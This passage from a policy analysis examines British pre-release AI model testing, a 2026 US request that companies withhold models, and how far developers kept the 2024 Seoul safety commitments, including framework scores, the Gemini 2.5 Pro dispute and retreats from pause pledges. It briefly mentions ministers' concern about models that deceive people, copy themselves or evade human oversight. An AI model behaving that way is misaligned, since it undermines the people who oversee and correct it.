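Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. He connected the request to the 22 September launches of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute can test public models like anyone else, so with those three it mainly lost the chance to find faults before users did. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 was more serious because the institute had no public version to test.

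The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented by then. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The actual interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had already held back a model before Politico's story. The reversal permitted companies to share their models but did not require them to.

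The critics of 2024 worried that companies would put their commercial interests first, and mostly overlooked the risk that a company's own government would ask it to stop cooperating. In September 2026 at least one company that had cooperated with Britain for years stopped for that reason. Nothing in the Bletchley statement prevented this, and the statement had linked a government's role in testing to the models developed in its own country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggested that it also build up work that depends less on that access, such as research on verifying what AI agents do and support for British testing firms.

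### The missing law

British politicians have discussed making the arrangement compulsory since the day the companies agreed to it. On 2 November 2023 Labour, then in opposition, said that if elected it would require companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release (UKTN, 2023). In February 2024 the Conservative government spoke of "future binding requirements". Labour won the 2024 election and by November had set out plans to give the institute a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed this partly because it would give developers "long-term clarity" on how to work with the institute.

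A statutory footing could just make the institute permanent and more independent of ministers, or it could also let the institute demand models. Only the power to demand models would change the position described here, and Ilott and Leung did not say which powers they expected.

Neither had happened by November 2026. In 2025 a Labour source told The Guardian that the AI bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. A science minister has also said that the voluntary approach might stay (MLex, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no power to compel a company to share a model, and would need legislation to get it.

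It is less clear how much such a law would have helped in September 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed making access a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. This condition would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a strong reason to resist the White House's request, at least for models they wanted to sell in Britain. It would have done little to secure access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

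## Whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments

The British and Korean governments published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day after the institute announced Leung's appointment as chief technology officer. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. Magic and Nvidia, both American, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax joined later. The UK government last updated its list of signatories, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

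Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would measure and respond to severe risks from its models. It is easy to check whether a company published a framework, but harder to tell whether it kept its promises about what the framework should contain and what the company would do if a model proved dangerous.

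### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most of the text is about managing risk. Companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, always before release and "as appropriate" before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes to them. Finally, they agreed to describe how they would keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.

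When a model reaches a threshold, a company may continue developing or releasing it only if the company judges that the remaining risk is below that threshold. If no protection can achieve that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, described this in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

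Companies also promised to be accountable for all this work, by assigning roles and resources to it, and to be transparent about how they carry it out. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models.

The company therefore makes almost every important judgement. It sets the risk thresholds, tests its own model and decides whether its protections are good enough. Its home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters, may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The UK is not the home government of any signatory, because none has its headquarters in Britain. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why.

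### What governments promised

Governments made their own agreements at Seoul. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint goals of AI governance. They attached a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* treats this statement as the founding document of the network of national institutes that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched at the summit. Kenya joined the network as a separate member, but Germany and Italy, which signed the statement, did not.

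The next day, 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement that Ilott and Leung later cited. It covered the risks of AI helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight. The ministers were concerned about non-state groups acquiring such weapons, and about models that deceive people or copy themselves. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

The ministers also promised to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals ready for discussion by the Paris summit. Governments agreed on none in Paris, and there is no sign that they have since. This weakened the companies' commitments too, because companies had promised to align their own thresholds with international agreements their home governments had joined, and without shared thresholds they had little to align with.

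The institute followed up with the companies by holding an invitation-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024, for about 100 people from the signatories and research organisations. According to the AI Security Institute, the aim was to discuss the hardest problems in designing safety frameworks and putting them into practice. The UK government asked participants for ideas on model evaluations, transparency and ways of setting thresholds. GovAI, which Leung had helped found, co-organised the conference. She may well have been involved, but any part she had is undocumented.

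### Who published a framework

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released its framework days before the summit. The other signatories had almost nine months to write one, and several of the largest, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the deadline.

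The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies just after the Paris summit. It found that ten had not fully met the commitment. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, ten of the original 16 signatories had clearly done what they promised. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers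 evidence up to June 2026.

Still, nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, but the summit probably led them to do it sooner, since they shared a deadline.

### What the frameworks contain

The institute has described the common features of the frameworks but has not scored them. The most detailed scores are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency. The team gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

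Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have scored much higher using existing practices, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria come from industries with decades of experience and go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. The scores also measure what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. The results are more useful for judging whether companies kept their commitments where the criteria are closest to the Seoul text.

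The companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to continue with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on thresholds. The Seoul text includes a note that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, although evasion of human oversight was one of the two dangers ministers had singled out.

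Accountability was also weak. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Transparency scores for sharing test results ranged from zero to 77%, and no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented complaint that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins" on standard tests. The release came without a model card, the document in which developers report how they tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had already said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had run safety tests but would publish the results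 when the model was ready for full production. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users.

Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific results, which reported significant improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. Google said that outside testers had taken part but did not identify them.

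On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the parliamentarians demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

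A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and said that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked the model. The company named three of the other testers, including Apollo Research, but acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after releasing the model.

The complaint about lateness is weaker than it looks, because although Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations, the Seoul text sets no date for doing so and does not define deployment. It also does not require a company to give the British institute a model before release. Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend, because it had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Saying that unnamed "third-party external testers" were involved explains very little, and Google named them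 only after five months and under public pressure.

Other companies did no better. When the letter appeared, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models performed better on many tests. The Seoul promises cover only frontier models, so a company can avoid them by deciding that a new model is not one.

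### The retreat from stopping

Whether a company would stop work on a dangerous model matters more than whether it published its framework late, and the frameworks have become weaker on this point. For example, Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that in 2025 the company replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that it "may" arrange such testing. xAI's February draft also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities in July, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them.

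Google DeepMind extended its framework to new dangers, including manipulation, but made other parts vaguer. It had previously defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration. Google also allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

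The most prominent change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google, published a long explanation of its reasons.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Its seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on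 catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore call for some caution, but the changes are visible in the companies' published documents.

The companies have an argument for linking their limits to what competitors do. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the danger still arises, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. But every company can reason this way. When one releases a risky model, the next can say that its own adds little to the existing danger, which lowers the standard for everyone. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify.

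Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments depends on what counts as a change of "approach", which the commitments permit. Companies may change how they keep risk below a threshold, and Anthropic gave its reasons. But they also promised to stop if they cannot do so, with no exception for what competitors do. A company that makes stopping depend on its rivals has changed the promise itself, not just its approach. It could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may define them by how much it adds to existing risk. The wording allows that reply, and the signatories gave nobody the authority to reject it.

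### From promise to law

Bengio welcomed the commitments at Seoul but said that regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some regulation has since followed. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties to manage severe risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

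The best case for the Seoul commitments is that they made it normal for developers to have a safety framework, which gave lawmakers something to build on. Crediting the summit with the laws would go too far, because the leading companies already had frameworks and many other people were calling for regulation. The legal duty goes further than the voluntary one. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it has signed the EU code, which requires it to give one to a regulator.

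The laws only partly resolve the objection that companies write their own limits. In California, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. It is also still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations, but Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.
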